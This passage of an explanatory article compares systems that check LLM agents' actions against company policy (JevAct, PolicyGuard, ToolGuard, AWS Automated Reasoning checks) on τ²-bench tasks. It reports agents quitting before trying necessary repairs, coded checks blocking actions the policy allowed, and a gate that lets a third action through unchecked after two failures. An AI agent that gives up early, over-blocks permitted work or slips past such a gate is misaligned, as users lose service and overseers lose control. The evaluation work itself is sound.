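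Much of the improvement came from rewriting the guidelines. With the original guideline, GPT-4.1 was right about 76% of the time. Adding the more explicit rule to the prompt raised this to 84%, and the full system reached 93%. A company could therefore get nearly half of the gain without a solver, by stating its rules more clearly.

The solver made a larger difference to consistency. Malik and colleagues repeated every check ten times. With the original guideline in the prompt, accuracy fell from 76.1% for a single attempt to 69.1% when all ten had to be right (pass^10). With the full system, it fell only from 93.4% to 92.1%. The system gave the same answer all ten times for 97.0% of the pairs, so about 5% of the pairs got the same wrong answer every time.

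The advantage over newer models seems to be smaller. On 40 of the guidelines and four of the contracts, the team compared their system with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which received the guidelines in plain English. Cowork scored 52.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 65.4 with Claude Opus 4.6. The system with formal rules scored 70.8 with an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, only about five points more than Cowork with Opus 4.6. The team didn't test models released since then, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the contracts and the rulebook are confidential.

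### Checking an agent's actions before they happen

For a customer-service agent, the natural place for a formal check is just before the agent changes a record. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check of this kind, a "decision gate" called JevAct. Before the agent goes into service, a language model turns the company's policy into two kinds of checks. Some are ordinary code that checks facts in the records, such as whether a customer booked a flight within the last 24 hours. Others are yes-or-no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed a cancellation. A small separate model answers these questions and gives a probability for each answer.

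If a check fails, the agent gets an explanation and can revise its action. After two failed checks, the system carries out any third action without checking it, so the gate can't guarantee that the agent will follow the policy.

The test used airline and telephone-company tasks from τ²-bench. With the gate, the share of airline tasks solved in all three attempts rose for four of six models and fell for two. GPT-4.1 rose from 36% to 46%, for instance, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 68% to 66%. On the telephone tasks, all eight models improved, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 39.5% to 80.7%. Those tasks also had a check that stopped agents from giving up before trying all the necessary repairs, which may explain most of the gain. The gain disappeared when a different language model played the customer, so it may not carry over to real customers.

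A smaller test measured the parts of the gate separately. GPT-4.1 solved 50% of the airline tasks without the gate, 57% with only the questions, 68% with only the code and 72% with both. Asking the agent to reconsider every change, without checking anything, left it at 50%. Most of the improvement seems to come from the code, but the test ran only once on 50 tasks, so small differences mean little.

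Even a perfect gate would miss some mistakes. In a sample of 101 incorrect actions, 42 broke none of the rules that the compiled questions check. The questions came from the policy, but these actions were wrong because they didn't match what the customer had asked for. An agent at the shop could refund the wrong pair of headphones without breaking any of the five rules.

### Duties that depend on the conversation

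Another system named PolicyGuard, unrelated to Fujitsu's, uses a language model to do the check. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) argue in *POLICYGUARD* that many formal checks use too little information. A coded check often has access only to the action's arguments, the details the agent passes to the tool, such as the booking number and the amount. But a policy may also require the agent to obtain consent, offer insurance or look something up first. They found that 29 of the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy depend on the conversation or earlier lookups.

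The tool receives the same booking data whether or not the customer agreed to the booking. A check that uses only this data must return the same result in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

Their verifier reads the whole conversation, the policy and a checklist that a language model has generated from it. If something is missing, it blocks the action and tells the agent what to do next. The team compared it with ToolGuard, which uses coded checks that can't see the conversation. These are the shares of 50 airline tasks that each agent solved in all four attempts:

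| Agent | No check | Coded checks | Verifier that reads the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

The coded checks made two of the three agents worse by blocking actions that the policy allowed. Of the 26 tasks that required a change to the records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably solved 13 without checks but only five with the coded checks. A version of the verifier that had only the policy and no checklist also needed to see the conversation. When the researchers hid the conversation from it, the agent failed all 104 attempts at those tasks.

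The verifier's gains are modest, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain of six percentage points amounts to three tasks. On τ²-bench's telephone tasks, the verifier raised GPT-5.4's score from 19% to 20%. The verifier is itself a language model, so it can misread the policy or the conversation.

Kang and colleagues make a strong case against checks that examine only the action, but not against code in general. JevAct also uses the conversation, and it handles dates and amounts with code. Similarly, the shop could use a program to calculate the $200 and a model to check that the customer had agreed to take it as store credit, if the shop required that agreement.

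### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), already sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a model's answer with a formal version of a customer's policy. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer uploads a document, the service extracts logical rules and variables from it, and the customer reviews and tests them. When a chatbot writes an answer, a language model translates the conversation into those variables, and the service checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or relies on an unstated assumption.

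The service only reports what it finds. The company's own software has to decide whether to block the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer a question.

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). There seems to be no published independent test of this claim. "Up to" means the figure describes the best result, not a typical one. It also measures how well the checks detect correct responses, while a company worried about a case like Air Canada's would most want to know how well they catch wrong ones.

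AWS also promises "provable assurance" and mathematical rigour. This fairly describes the logical step, since a solver can prove that a conclusion follows from its rules. But a language model must first translate the policy and the answer, and AWS's documentation says that accuracy depends on that translation. It recommends documents with clear, unambiguous rules and warns that nested conditions or contradictions may not translate well. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) likewise says that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer defines the policy.

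The documentation gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim to be allowed to hand in homework late. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may judge the claim valid. The shop's nine lines of code also lack a variable for how the headphones broke, so once the model has written `faulty`, a customer who dropped them gets the full $200.
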